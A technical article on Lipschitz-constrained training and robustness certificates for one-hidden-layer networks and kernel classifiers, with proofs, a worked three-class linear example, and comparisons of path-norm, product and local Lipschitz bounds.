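# Lipschitz-constrained training for certified robustness of shallow networks and kernel classifiers

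## Adversarial perturbations, Lipschitz constants and the two kinds of classifier

Lipschitz-constrained training is a family of methods for fitting a classifier whose outputs change only slowly as its input changes. The aim is a classifier whose decisions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. Given an image of a handwritten digit, for instance, one computes a distance and proves that no alteration smaller than that distance changes the predicted digit. This proof is called a robustness certificate. The methods exist for networks of many depths, but they are easiest to follow and check in two simple kinds of model: neural networks with one hidden layer, and kernel classifiers, which compare a new input with stored training examples.

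The vulnerability of classifiers to adversarial changes first drew attention as a security problem, as when spammers reword their mail to get past filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) showed that an attacker can evade support vector machines (a common kernel classifier) and neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's output. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), an attacker who doesn't know the classifier precisely can still find changes that work by using a substitute trained on substitute data. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, where the change could be too small for a person to see, and named the altered images adversarial examples.

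### Scores, margins and the smallest change that matters

A classifier with K classes computes a score f_j(x) for each class j at input x and predicts the class c with the highest score. The margin over a rival class j is f_c(x) − f_j(x). Unless stated otherwise, the rival is the class with the second-highest score. An input with a margin of zero lies on the decision boundary.

To speak of a small change one needs a measure of size, and here it is the L2 norm. For a change δ = (δ_1, …, δ_d) to an input of d numbers,

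‖δ‖₂ = √(δ_1² + … + δ_d²),

which is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each image as 28 × 28 = 784 grey values between 0 and 1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of norm 1. So is shifting 100 pixels by 0.1 each. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has norm 2.8.

The quantity of interest is the norm of the smallest change that alters the decision:

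minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f_l(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) for some class l ≠ c,

with the further condition, for images, that every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give a feel for the numbers. They took one MNIST image of a 1 and searched for decision-changing perturbations of three one-hidden-layer networks. They found one of norm 1.2 for a network trained with weight decay, 1.1 for one trained with dropout, and 2.6 for one trained with their own penalty on score gradients. Spread evenly, a norm of 1.1 is about 0.04 per pixel, and the altered image was still plainly a 1. At 2.6 the image had come to lie between a 1 and an 8, so the new answer, 8, was arguably right.

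### What a failed attack leaves open

The minimisation is typically non-convex, so a search can settle in a local minimum that is much worse than the global one. An attack searches for a suitable δ anyway, usually by stepping along the gradient of the scores. The norm of the δ it finds, called the attack distance, is an upper bound on the true minimum. If the attack fails, we can conclude nothing about the minimum, because a suitable δ may exist where the attack did not search.

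A defence can easily make gradient attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. For example, if every pixel is rounded to one of eight grey levels before the image reaches the network, almost every tiny change to a pixel leaves the scores exactly the same. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so it gives the attack no direction to search in. But the decision boundary has barely moved, and an attacker who computes gradients without the rounding step will often find a perturbation that crosses it.

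Published defences have failed in much this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to the attacker. Better attacks can get around this problem. Croce and Hein later combined several complementary attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that the measured robustness of many trusted models dropped significantly under this test.

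A lower bound is worth more. A certified radius is a number r with a proof that no δ of norm below r changes the decision. It holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, and against sensor noise too. Together the two kinds of bound bracket the unknown:

certified radius ≤ smallest decision-changing perturbation ≤ attack distance.

One can also try to compute the middle term exactly with a constraint solver. Katz and colleagues did this for ReLU networks in 2017 and proved that the exact problem is NP-complete. In the worst case, the running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with the size of the network.

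In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the past ten years of this work, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier is wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the ball. This distinction matters in practice. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes an audit that planted deliberately mislabelled examples in robust training and exposed weaknesses in both empirical and certified defences that the usual evaluation had missed. A common summary figure therefore combines stability and correctness. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test points that the classifier gets right and for which the certified radius is at least ε.

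Robustness and certifiability are also separate properties, as Brau and colleagues point out. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance to its boundary has a closed form, but its certificates are tiny if its margins are small. A heavily trained deep network may be hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it.

### The Lipschitz constant

The route to a lower bound goes through the speed at which scores can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest L for which

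|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ L ‖u − v‖₂ for all inputs u and v.

If L is 5, moving the input by 0.1 changes g by at most 0.5.

For a differentiable g defined on the whole input space, L equals the supremum of the gradient norm ‖∇g(x)‖₂ over all x. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state this standard lemma in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. It holds because the change in g from u to v is the integral of its slope along the straight line between them, and the slope in any direction is at most the gradient norm at that point. Hein and Andriushchenko note that the rule extends to functions with kinks, provided they are piecewise differentiable.

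The constant above is global, meaning that it covers all inputs. A local Lipschitz constant covers only a ball of radius R around one input x, and it can be far smaller. For example, g(t) = tanh(10t) is nearly flat except for a steep rise around zero. Its global constant is 10, but its slope never exceeds 0.002 between t = 0.5 and t = 1.5. Good classifiers are rather similar, nearly flat within each class and steep between classes. Hein and Andriushchenko argue for local constants because the steep regions alone determine the global one. The problem is worse in deep networks. As the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains, a standard global bound grows exponentially with depth, while the gradients near a given input may be much smaller. However, using local constants requires a new bound for every input, and each result holds only inside its ball.

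Decisions depend on differences between scores, so the relevant constant is the Lipschitz constant of f_c − f_j, called the cross-Lipschitz constant. Adding the same wildly varying function to every score would greatly increase each score's Lipschitz constant, but the function cancels in the differences, so the decisions and the cross-Lipschitz constant would stay the same.

Dividing the margin by a bound on the cross-Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius, so a large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but the margin fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. The average slope over that distance was roughly 146, so no valid Lipschitz constant for the margin can be lower. On the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified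 radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ordinary network's margin reached zero.

### Networks with one hidden layer

A one-hidden-layer network, or shallow network, computes

f_j(x) = Σ_r w_jr σ(⟨u_r, x⟩).

Hidden unit r multiplies the input values by its input weights u_r and adds them up, which gives the inner product ⟨u_r, x⟩. It passes the sum through a fixed activation function σ. The score of class j is then a sum of these results with output weights w_jr. (Real networks usually add constant offsets, which change little in what follows.)

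The commonest activation is the ReLU, σ(t) = max{0, t}, which has a kink at zero. Softplus is a smooth version,

σ_α(t) = (1/α) log(1 + e^(αt)),

and the larger α is, the closer it hugs the ReLU. With α = 10, the value Hein and Andriushchenko used in networks of 1,024 hidden units, the two never differ by more than 0.07. They chose softplus because their certificate assumes a continuous gradient. The slope of softplus is 1/(1 + e^(−αt)), always between 0 and 1, and the slope of the ReLU is 0 or 1, so both activations have Lipschitz constant 1. For the whole network the chain rule gives

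∇f_j(x) = Σ_r w_jr σ′(⟨u_r, x⟩) u_r.

This line contains everything that can make a score steep: large output weights, large input weights, and many active units whose contributions to the gradient point in the same direction.

Weight decay and dropout are the standard regularisation methods usually used for comparison with such networks. Weight decay adds the squared Euclidean norm of all the weights, multiplied by a chosen coefficient, to the training loss, so training keeps a weight large only where that reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, which discourages the network from depending on any one unit. Neither method penalises the score gradient itself, and *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) reported that dropout does not significantly reduce vulnerability.

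### Kernel classifiers

A kernel classifier keeps its training points x_1, …, x_n and scores a new input by its similarity to them:

f_j(x) = Σ_i a_ji k(x_i, x).

The kernel k measures similarity, and training chooses the coefficients a_ji. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST and ten classes there are 600,000 of them. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x_i, x) = exp(−γ ‖x_i − x‖₂²),

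which is 1 when the two points coincide and has fallen to about 0.37 at distance 1/√γ. That distance is the kernel width. A narrow kernel lets each training point influence only its close surroundings, so the scores can rise and fall quickly. Hein and Andriushchenko tied the width to the data, trying values between half and 1.4 times the average distance from a training image to its 40 nearest neighbours.

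Each kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS, and in that space every function has a norm. For f(x) = Σ_i a_i k(x_i, x) the square of the RKHS norm is

‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j).

Standard kernel training penalises this squared norm, where a network would use weight decay. Suppose f must equal +1 at one training point and −1 at another. If the points are so far apart that their similarity is practically zero, coefficients of 1 and −1 are enough and the squared norm is 2. If their similarity is 0.99, the coefficients must be 100 and −100 and the squared norm is 200. The penalty therefore discourages sharp reversals over short distances, which already gives kernel classifiers some bias towards slow change. However, it also penalises higher derivatives, which Hein and Andriushchenko consider irrelevant to robustness.

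### From layer norms to certificates for single inputs

Szegedy and colleagues (2014), who named adversarial examples, also proposed using Lipschitz constants against them. They bounded how much each layer of a deep network could amplify a change in its input. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the bound is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product of the layer bounds is a bound for the whole network. These bounds were large, which suggested penalising the layer norms during training, but *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) notes that the earlier paper gave no algorithm or experiment for this.

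After each training step, Cisse and colleagues adjusted every hidden weight matrix to bring its rows closer to orthonormal, which keeps its spectral norm near 1. They tested on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, perturbing each image by about a hundredth of its norm. Their best network kept 55.4% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for a conventionally regularised one. The perturbations came from a one-step gradient attack, and as with any measurement by attack, a stronger attack might lower the accuracy further. They did not compute a certified radius for any image, and because the adjustment is approximate, the bound of 1 on each layer's norm is not strict.

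Later in 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko supplied the missing lower bound for each individual input. They present it as the first formal guarantee of this kind. Since the exact solver of Katz and colleagues dates from the same year, the claim is safest if limited to the first radius for a single input that can be computed from a formula, without searching over the network's states. Much of the later work was on deep networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate for these networks takes no more computation than one ordinary evaluation of the network.

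### Why study shallow models

A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units has 1,024 paths from a given pixel to a given score. Adding a second such layer raises the number to over a million, and a careful bound on the local Lipschitz constant has to account for almost every path separately. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore used one hidden layer in their main experiments, so that they could compute both the certified radius and the attack distance for the same image and measure the gap between them. For residual networks with 32 layers, they could report only attack distances.

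If the certified lower bound is close to the upper bound found by an attack, the two give a good estimate of the smallest adversarial perturbation. A wide gap means that the certificate is loose, the attack is weak, or both. This comparison is routine for shallow models, but they are less accurate than deep ones. The difference is slight on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Hein and Andriushchenko got mixed results from their penalty and suspected that their network classified too poorly for better robustness to show.

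## From a margin and a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate divides the margin by a local bound on the cross-Lipschitz constant, and it rests on one theorem.

Suppose the classifier predicts class c at x and every score has a continuous gradient. For each rival class j, write g_j = f_c − f_j for the score difference, so that g_j(x) is the margin over j. Let L_j(R) be the local cross-Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius R around x:

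L_j(R) = max ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖₂ over all y with ‖y − x‖₂ ≤ R.

Then no perturbation of norm below α changes the decision, where

α = max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j ≠ c of g_j(x) / L_j(R) }.

### The proof

Fix a radius R, a rival j and a perturbation δ of norm at most R. Walk in a straight line from x to x + δ and add up the slope of g_j along the way. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

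g_j(x + δ) = g_j(x) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g_j(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

The inner product under the integral is the slope in the direction of travel. Hölder's inequality limits its size:

|⟨∇g_j(x + tδ), δ⟩| ≤ ‖∇g_j(x + tδ)‖₂ ‖δ‖₂.

For the L2 norm, this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The theorem also holds for other norms if we measure the gradient in the matching dual norm. For example, if the attacker can change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, the gradient norm becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

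Every point on the line lies in the ball of radius R, so the gradient norm there is at most L_j(R). Hence

g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L_j(R) ‖δ‖₂.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖₂ < g_j(x) / L_j(R), and then class j's score stays below class c's. We assumed that δ stays inside the ball, so the guarantee holds only for ‖δ‖₂ below the smaller of this quotient and R. To cover every class j ≠ c, we take the smallest quotient over j. The argument works for any R, so we can choose the R that gives the largest certified radius.

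Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) illustrate the same argument in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* by plotting g_j against the distance moved from x. The curve must stay inside a double cone whose tip is at the height of the margin and whose edges have slopes L and −L. The lower edge reaches zero at distance margin/L, so the curve cannot reach zero any sooner. They start from the definition of the Lipschitz constant and skip the integral, which lets them include ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at the kinks.

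Hein and Andriushchenko state the theorem for perturbations of norm up to and including α, but at exactly α another class's score can equal the predicted class's, so the strict inequality in Luo and colleagues' version is safer. For images, one may take the maximum in L_j(R) over only those points of the ball whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. The proof still holds because the line between two valid images contains only valid images, and the certified radius may be larger. The proof needs L_j(R) itself or an upper bound on it. Weng and colleagues estimated the constant for large networks from gradients sampled in the ball, but a sample can miss the point where the gradient is largest, so Luo and colleagues do not count the estimate as a certificate.

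### Finding the best ball

A larger ball allows a larger guarantee, but it may also include steeper parts of the score difference. As R grows, L_j(R) grows or stays the same, so the quotient g_j(x)/L_j(R) shrinks or stays the same. (Hein and Andriushchenko write that their bound on the constant decreases with R, but it is the quotient that decreases.) Increasing R improves the guarantee while R is smaller than the quotient, but can only weaken it once the quotient is smaller, so the best R is where the two are equal.

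The earlier function tanh(10t) can also serve as the score difference for a one-dimensional input t. At t = 1, the margin is almost exactly 1, and the decision boundary, at t = 0, is a distance of 1 away. A certificate based on the global Lipschitz constant of 10 has radius 0.1.

With local constants, binary search starts from an interval that contains the crossing, here 0 to 1, and tries the midpoint:

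- At R = 0.5 the steepest slope in the ball is about 0.0018 and the quotient is about 550. That is larger than R, so the crossing lies to the right.
- At R = 0.75 the quotient is about 3.8, still larger than R.
- At R = 0.875 the ball reaches into the steep region and the quotient drops to 0.36, so the crossing lies to the left.

Further halvings converge to a certified radius of R ≈ 0.83, which is more than eight times the global radius and not far below the true distance of 1. The trial at R = 0.5 also shows why we need to take the minimum with R. Without it, we would have "certified" a radius of 550 for an input at distance 1 from the boundary.

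The search can stop at any time, because the smaller of the two terms is a valid radius for every R. Ten halvings narrow the interval by a factor of about a thousand. In practice, a computable upper bound replaces L_j(R), and the search works the same way if that bound also grows with R. In a ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant may jump when the ball reaches a kink, so the two terms change order without ever being equal. The search then converges to the value of R at which the jump occurs.

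### Global constants and the factors 1, √2 and 2

If a Lipschitz constant holds over all inputs, the cap R is unnecessary and a single division gives the certified radius. This division has three versions in use, which differ in what the constant L bounds.

Suppose the score differences g_j, each the predicted class's score minus rival j's, all satisfy |g_j(u) − g_j(v)| ≤ L ‖u − v‖₂. A perturbation of norm ε then lowers each margin g_j(x) by at most Lε, so the certified radius is the smallest margin divided by L. If each rival has its own constant L_j ≤ L, the radius is the smallest of the quotients g_j(x)/L_j, which is at least as large. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the result this way. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes the corresponding test for a fixed ε, which checks that each rival's margin stays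 positive throughout the ball of radius ε.

**If L bounds the whole score vector**, then ‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ L ‖u − v‖₂, where f(x) is the list of all K scores. If a perturbation of norm at most ε changes the winning score f_c by a and a rival score f_j by b, then a² + b² ≤ (Lε)². The margin shrinks most, by √2 Lε, when f_c falls and f_j rises by Lε/√2 each, so the certified radius is margin/(√2 L). Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. It suits networks built from layers with known Lipschitz constants, because the product of those constants is a valid L for the whole vector.

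If L bounds each score separately, a perturbation of size ε can lower the winning score by as much as Lε and raise a rival's by as much as Lε, so the certified radius is margin/(2L). Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, begin with a slightly finer version that gives each score its own constant and divides the margin by the sum of the two. They then replace that sum with the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores, because the winner and the rival rarely change at their maximum rates in opposite directions.

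A smaller factor does not guarantee a larger radius, because L is a different constant in each form. If ten scores are all nearly the same function, with Lipschitz constant 1, the vector of scores has a constant of about √10, so the second form divides the margin by about 4.5 and the third by only 2. With two classes and f_2 = −f_1, all three forms give the same radius. The exact constant of the difference never gives a smaller radius than the other two forms. It need not be harder to bound, either. When the last layer is linear, Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the constant of each difference using the difference between the two classes' output weights, and they used this form in their experiments.

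It's easy to get these factors wrong. Suppose a perturbation changes no pixel by more than ε, and each of the network's scores changes by at most Kε as a result. The top score can fall by Kε while a rival rises by Kε, so the condition for robustness should be margin > 2Kε. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) gives it as margin > Kε/2, which is too small by a factor of four.

Using a global constant instead of local ones can greatly reduce the certified radius. In Hein and Andriushchenko's networks, local constants gave radii up to about eight times as large on average. But Leino and colleagues proved that this loss is avoidable in principle. If local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, then there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and whose global constant certifies them all at ε. Its scores rise at a constant rate with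 distance from the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, we could replace tanh(10t) with t, which gives the same decisions, a global constant of 1, and a certified radius of exactly 1 at t = 1. The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists, and Leino and colleagues caution that training may not find it.

### A linear classifier with three classes

For a linear classifier f_j(x) = ⟨w_j, x⟩ the certificate is exact. Take two input values, x = (2, 1), and the weights

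w_1 = (3, 0), w_2 = (2, 0), w_3 = (−1, 3).

The scores are 6, 4 and 1, so the classifier predicts class 1. The margin over class 2 is 2 and the margin over class 3 is 5.

The gradient of f_1 − f_2 is w_1 − w_2 = (1, 0), with norm 1. The gradient of f_1 − f_3 is w_1 − w_3 = (4, −3), with norm 5. Both gradients are constant, so the local and global Lipschitz constants are equal. Dividing each margin by its Lipschitz constant gives 2/1 = 2 for class 2 and 5/5 = 1 for class 3, so the certified radius is the smaller value, 1. Class 3 determines the radius even though class 2 has the second-highest score, so checking only class 2 would give an incorrect radius of 2.

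To see that 1 cannot be improved, move x against the gradient of f_1 − f_3 by a distance of 1. The perturbation is δ = (−0.8, 0.6) and the new input is (1.2, 1.6). Its scores are 3.6, 2.4 and 3.6, so class 3 has drawn level, and any further step in this direction makes it the winner. The certified radius and the smallest decision-changing perturbation are therefore equal. No step of the proof loses anything here. The slope is constant along the line, and because δ points directly against the gradient, Hölder's inequality holds with equality. (If the inputs have to stay between fixed limits, as pixels do, the nearest boundary point may be out of bounds. The certificate is then still valid but may be too cautious.)

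The coarser forms give smaller radii for the same classifier and the same input:

| What the constants bound | Constants | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Each difference from the winner, separately | 1 and 5 | min(2/1, 5/5) = 1 |
| Every difference, with one constant | 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Each score, with its own constant | 3, 2 and 3.16 | min(2/5, 5/6.16) = 0.40 |
| The whole score vector | 3.92 | 2/(√2 × 3.92) = 0.36 |
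| Each score, with one constant | 3.16 | 2/(2 × 3.16) = 0.32 |

All five radii are valid, but the last is less than a third of the true distance, even though every constant is known exactly for this classifier. The gap comes entirely from which quantities the constants measure. For a nonlinear classifier, any looseness in the constants would reduce the certified radius further.

### Shared terms

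The gap between the forms can become arbitrarily wide. Adding 100 times the first input value to all three scores of the linear classifier changes the weights to (103, 0), (102, 0) and (99, 3). The added term cancels in the differences, so the decisions don't change and the certificate based on differences is still 1. But the separate constants of the first two scores are now 103 and 102, so the certificate that adds them shrinks from 0.40 to 2/205, or about 0.01.

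Ordinary training does not remove such a shared term. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, depends only on the differences between scores, as Hein and Andriushchenko point out, so it has the same value with or without the term. If every score has a small Lipschitz constant, so does every difference between scores, by the triangle inequality. The converse is false, so a method that restricts each score separately rules out some robust classifiers.

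### Scaling

Multiplying all scores by a positive constant a preserves their order, so every decision stays the same. It also multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by a, so a cancels in their quotient and the certified radius doesn't change. For example, dividing the weights of the linear classifier by 1,000 reduces both the margin and the constant for class 3 from 5 to 0.005, and the certified radius is still 1.

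A small Lipschitz constant alone therefore does not show that a network is robust. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that if a network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L has constant 1 and the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness. Tsuzuku and colleagues made the same objection to the theory behind Parseval networks, which aims to keep the layer norms near 1. Adding a final layer that shrinks the scores could satisfy a limit on the constant, but every adversarial example would still work.

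Béthune and colleagues also showed that a network can satisfy the Lipschitz constraint and still have a decision boundary intricate enough to memorise random labels. They trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images, and it reached 99.96% accuracy on them.

The cancellation works only for multiplication by a constant. Classifiers often convert their scores into probabilities with softmax, which keeps the order of the scores but flattens large differences. With two classes and a margin of m, the probabilities differ by tanh(m/2), which is always less than 1. The Lipschitz constant of this difference can be as large as L/2, where L is the constant of the score difference. A global certificate computed from the probabilities with that constant therefore never exceeds 2/L, however large m is. For the same classifier at m = 10, the raw scores give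 a radius of 10/L, five times that limit. This is a good reason to compute certificates from the scores before softmax, as Tsuzuku and colleagues do.

Cross-entropy, unlike the certified radius, depends on scale. Once a network classifies its training points correctly, it can lower the loss by multiplying all its scores by a constant greater than 1, which doesn't move the decision boundaries or make any prediction more robust. With a limit on the Lipschitz constant, the network can enlarge its margins only by changing the shape of its score functions, and any increase in the margin at a point increases the certified radius there in proportion.

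## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a one-hidden-layer network

Nobody knows a fast way to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a network with a hidden layer, so practitioners use an upper bound. If the bound is twice the true constant, the certified radius is half what the true constant would give.

Take the predicted class c and a rival j, and write a_r = w_cr − w_jr for the difference between their output weights at hidden unit r. The score difference and its gradient are

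g(x) = Σ_r a_r σ(⟨u_r, x⟩) and ∇g(x) = Σ_r s_r a_r u_r, where s_r = σ′(⟨u_r, x⟩).

Each hidden unit contributes a vector a_r u_r to the network's gradient, scaled by the slope s_r of its activation. For ReLU and softplus, the slope lies between 0 and 1. The Lipschitz constant is the maximum length of the sum of these scaled vectors over all inputs.

A small example will serve for all the bounds. Let the input have two values, and let

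g(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − 1,

which is just |x₁| − 1. At x = (3, 0) the margin is 2. The nearest point of the decision boundary is (1, 0), at distance 2. There are two hidden units, with input weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and output weights of 1, so the arrows are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Only one unit is on at a time, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, and with that constant the certificate would cover the full distance of 2.

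### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit's slope is 0 or 1 except at the kink, so the gradient is the sum of one vector for each active unit. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum, among the subsets of units that some input activates. With 1,024 hidden units there are 2^1024 subsets, or about 10^308, which is too many to check. We also cannot choose the units one at a time, because whether a vector lengthens the sum depends on which others are in it.

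Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even for one hidden layer, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The squared length of the sum is

Σ_r Σ_m s_r s_m a_r a_m ⟨u_r, u_m⟩,

which is a convex quadratic function of the slopes. Maximising it is the same as minimising its negative, a concave quadratic function, over a hypercube with one dimension per hidden unit. That is a known NP-hard problem. Scaman and Virmaux showed that with well-chosen weights, any method for computing Lipschitz constants would solve it too.

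The difficulty depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of units. With only two inputs and no offsets, each unit switches on or off along a line through the origin. The 1,024 lines cut the plane into at most 2,048 sectors, and a computer can check them all. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that, under the exponential time hypothesis (a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP), the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, which is 784 for MNIST images.

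*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact methods, based on mixed-integer programming or branch-and-bound search, all of which take exponential time in the worst case. Scaman and Virmaux tried every combination of slopes only for layers of up to about 20 units. For larger layers they used a greedy search, which came within 1% of the optimum wherever they could check it. But a greedy search can miss the longest sum and return a value below the true constant, as Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. A certificate therefore needs an argument that covers all the subsets at once.

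### The path norm

The cheapest such argument is the triangle inequality. A sum of arrows is never longer than the total of their lengths, and the slopes are at most 1, so

‖∇g(x)‖₂ ≤ Σ_r |a_r| ‖u_r‖₂.

The right-hand side is the path norm, which weight decay also limits indirectly. For an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units, computing the lengths ‖u_r‖₂ takes about 800,000 multiplications. They are computed once and reused, so each pair of classes needs only another 1,024 multiplications.

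The path norm is exact if all the arrows point the same way and a single input activates every unit. In the example, the arrows point in opposite directions, but the path norm still adds their lengths, giving 1 + 1 = 2. The certified radius is therefore 2/2 = 1, half the true distance.

### The product bound

The product bound is the single-pair version of the layer-by-layer bound of Szegedy and colleagues. Let U be the matrix whose rows are the input weights u_r, and ‖U‖ its spectral norm. Hein and Andriushchenko derive the bound in three steps:

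|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ ‖σ(Ux) − σ(Uy)‖₂
≤ ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ ‖U(x − y)‖₂
≤ ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ ‖U‖ ‖x − y‖₂.

The first step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second from the activation being 1-Lipschitz, and the third from the definition of the spectral norm.

The usual way to compute ‖U‖ is power iteration, which multiplies a vector alternately by U and its transpose, rescaling it to length 1 each time. According to Luo and colleagues, the error after T rounds is proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values of U. If σ₂/σ₁ is 0.9, fifty rounds shrink the error by a factor of about 200. The estimate approaches σ₁ from below, so stopping early gives a value slightly too small for a valid certificate. For a 1,024 by 784 matrix, a full singular value decomposition is safer and still quick.

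Either bound can be the smaller one, depending on the weights. For 100 units with output weights of 1 and perpendicular input weights of length 1, the path norm is 100 and the product bound is 10, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. For two units with output weights 1 and 0.01 and input weights (0.01, 0) and (0, 1), the path norm is 0.02 and the product bound is about 1.

The second case has an easy remedy. Only the vectors a_r u_r appear in the gradient, so we can multiply a_r by any positive factor and divide u_r by the same factor before computing the bound. (In a ReLU network, this rescaling doesn't change the outputs.) If we choose the factors so that |a_r| = ‖u_r‖₂ for every unit, the squared norm of the output weights equals the path norm. ‖U‖ is at most the square root of Σ_r ‖u_r‖₂², which now equals the norm of the output weights, so the product bound cannot exceed the path norm.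 In the two-unit case, the bound falls from 1 to 0.014, which is the exact constant.

The |x₁| network is already balanced in this way. Its output weights (1, 1) have norm √2 and U has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2 and the certified radius is again 1.

The loss comes from treating the two layers separately. The product bound is exact only if the output weights respond most strongly to the hidden-layer change that U amplifies most. In the example, increasing x₁ changes the two units' inputs in the direction (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the output weights' direction, (1, 1). Switching one unit off brings the two directions closer but does not align them. Scaman and Virmaux worked out a typical case for wide layers in which one singular value dominates and the two directions are random. Even the most favourable slopes then give only 1/π of the product, so the bound is about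 three times too large.

### No other weights for |x₁| do better

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no one-hidden-layer ReLU network can compute |x₁| with a smaller product bound, whatever its weights or number of hidden units.

Suppose Σ_r a_r ReLU(⟨u_r, x⟩) = |x₁| for all x. Pick a point v with v₁ > 0 that is not perpendicular to any nonzero u_r. Let P be the set of units that are on at v and N the set of units that are on at −v. No unit belongs to both. The function's slope along x₁ is 1 at v and −1 at −v, so, writing u_r1 for the first entry of u_r,

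Σ_{r in P} a_r u_r1 = 1 and Σ_{r in N} a_r u_r1 = −1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

2 = Σ_{r in P} a_r u_r1 − Σ_{r in N} a_r u_r1 ≤ Σ_r |a_r| |u_r1| ≤ ‖a‖₂ √(Σ_r u_r1²) ≤ ‖a‖₂ ‖U‖.

The last step holds because √(Σ_r u_r1²) is the length of the vector Ue₁, where e₁ is the unit vector (1, 0, …, 0). The third expression in the chain is also at most the path norm, so the path norm is at least 2. If the units have offsets, the same argument works with v far enough from the origin.

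If we require a product bound of at most 1 during training, the steepest multiple of |x₁| that the network can represent is |x₁|/2, although |x₁| itself has Lipschitz constant 1. This constraint halves the possible margin.

### The local bound

Hein and Andriushchenko's local bound keeps track of which arrows oppose each other. It starts from the exact formula for the squared gradient norm at a point y:

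‖∇g(y)‖₂² = Σ_r Σ_m β_rm σ′(⟨u_r, y⟩) σ′(⟨u_m, y⟩), with β_rm = a_r a_m ⟨u_r, u_m⟩.

The coefficient β_rm is the inner product of vectors r and m. It is positive if they reinforce each other and negative if they partly cancel. When r = m, it is the squared length of vector r.

Now let y range over the ball of radius R around x. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the input to unit r can rise or fall by at most R‖u_r‖₂. Hein and Andriushchenko assume that σ′ is an increasing function, as it is for softplus, so the slope of unit r stays between

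l_r = σ′(⟨u_r, x⟩ − R‖u_r‖₂) and h_r = σ′(⟨u_r, x⟩ + R‖u_r‖₂).

To get an upper bound, give every reinforcing pair its highest slopes and every cancelling pair its lowest:

L(R)² ≤ Σ_r Σ_m [ max{β_rm, 0} h_r h_m + min{β_rm, 0} l_r l_m ].

A unit that stays off throughout the ball has h_r close to 0 and contributes almost nothing to the sum. If two units with opposing vectors both stay on, their l_r and l_m are close to 1, and the formula subtracts nearly all of the cancellation between them. Only units that might switch on or off inside the ball loosen the bound much.

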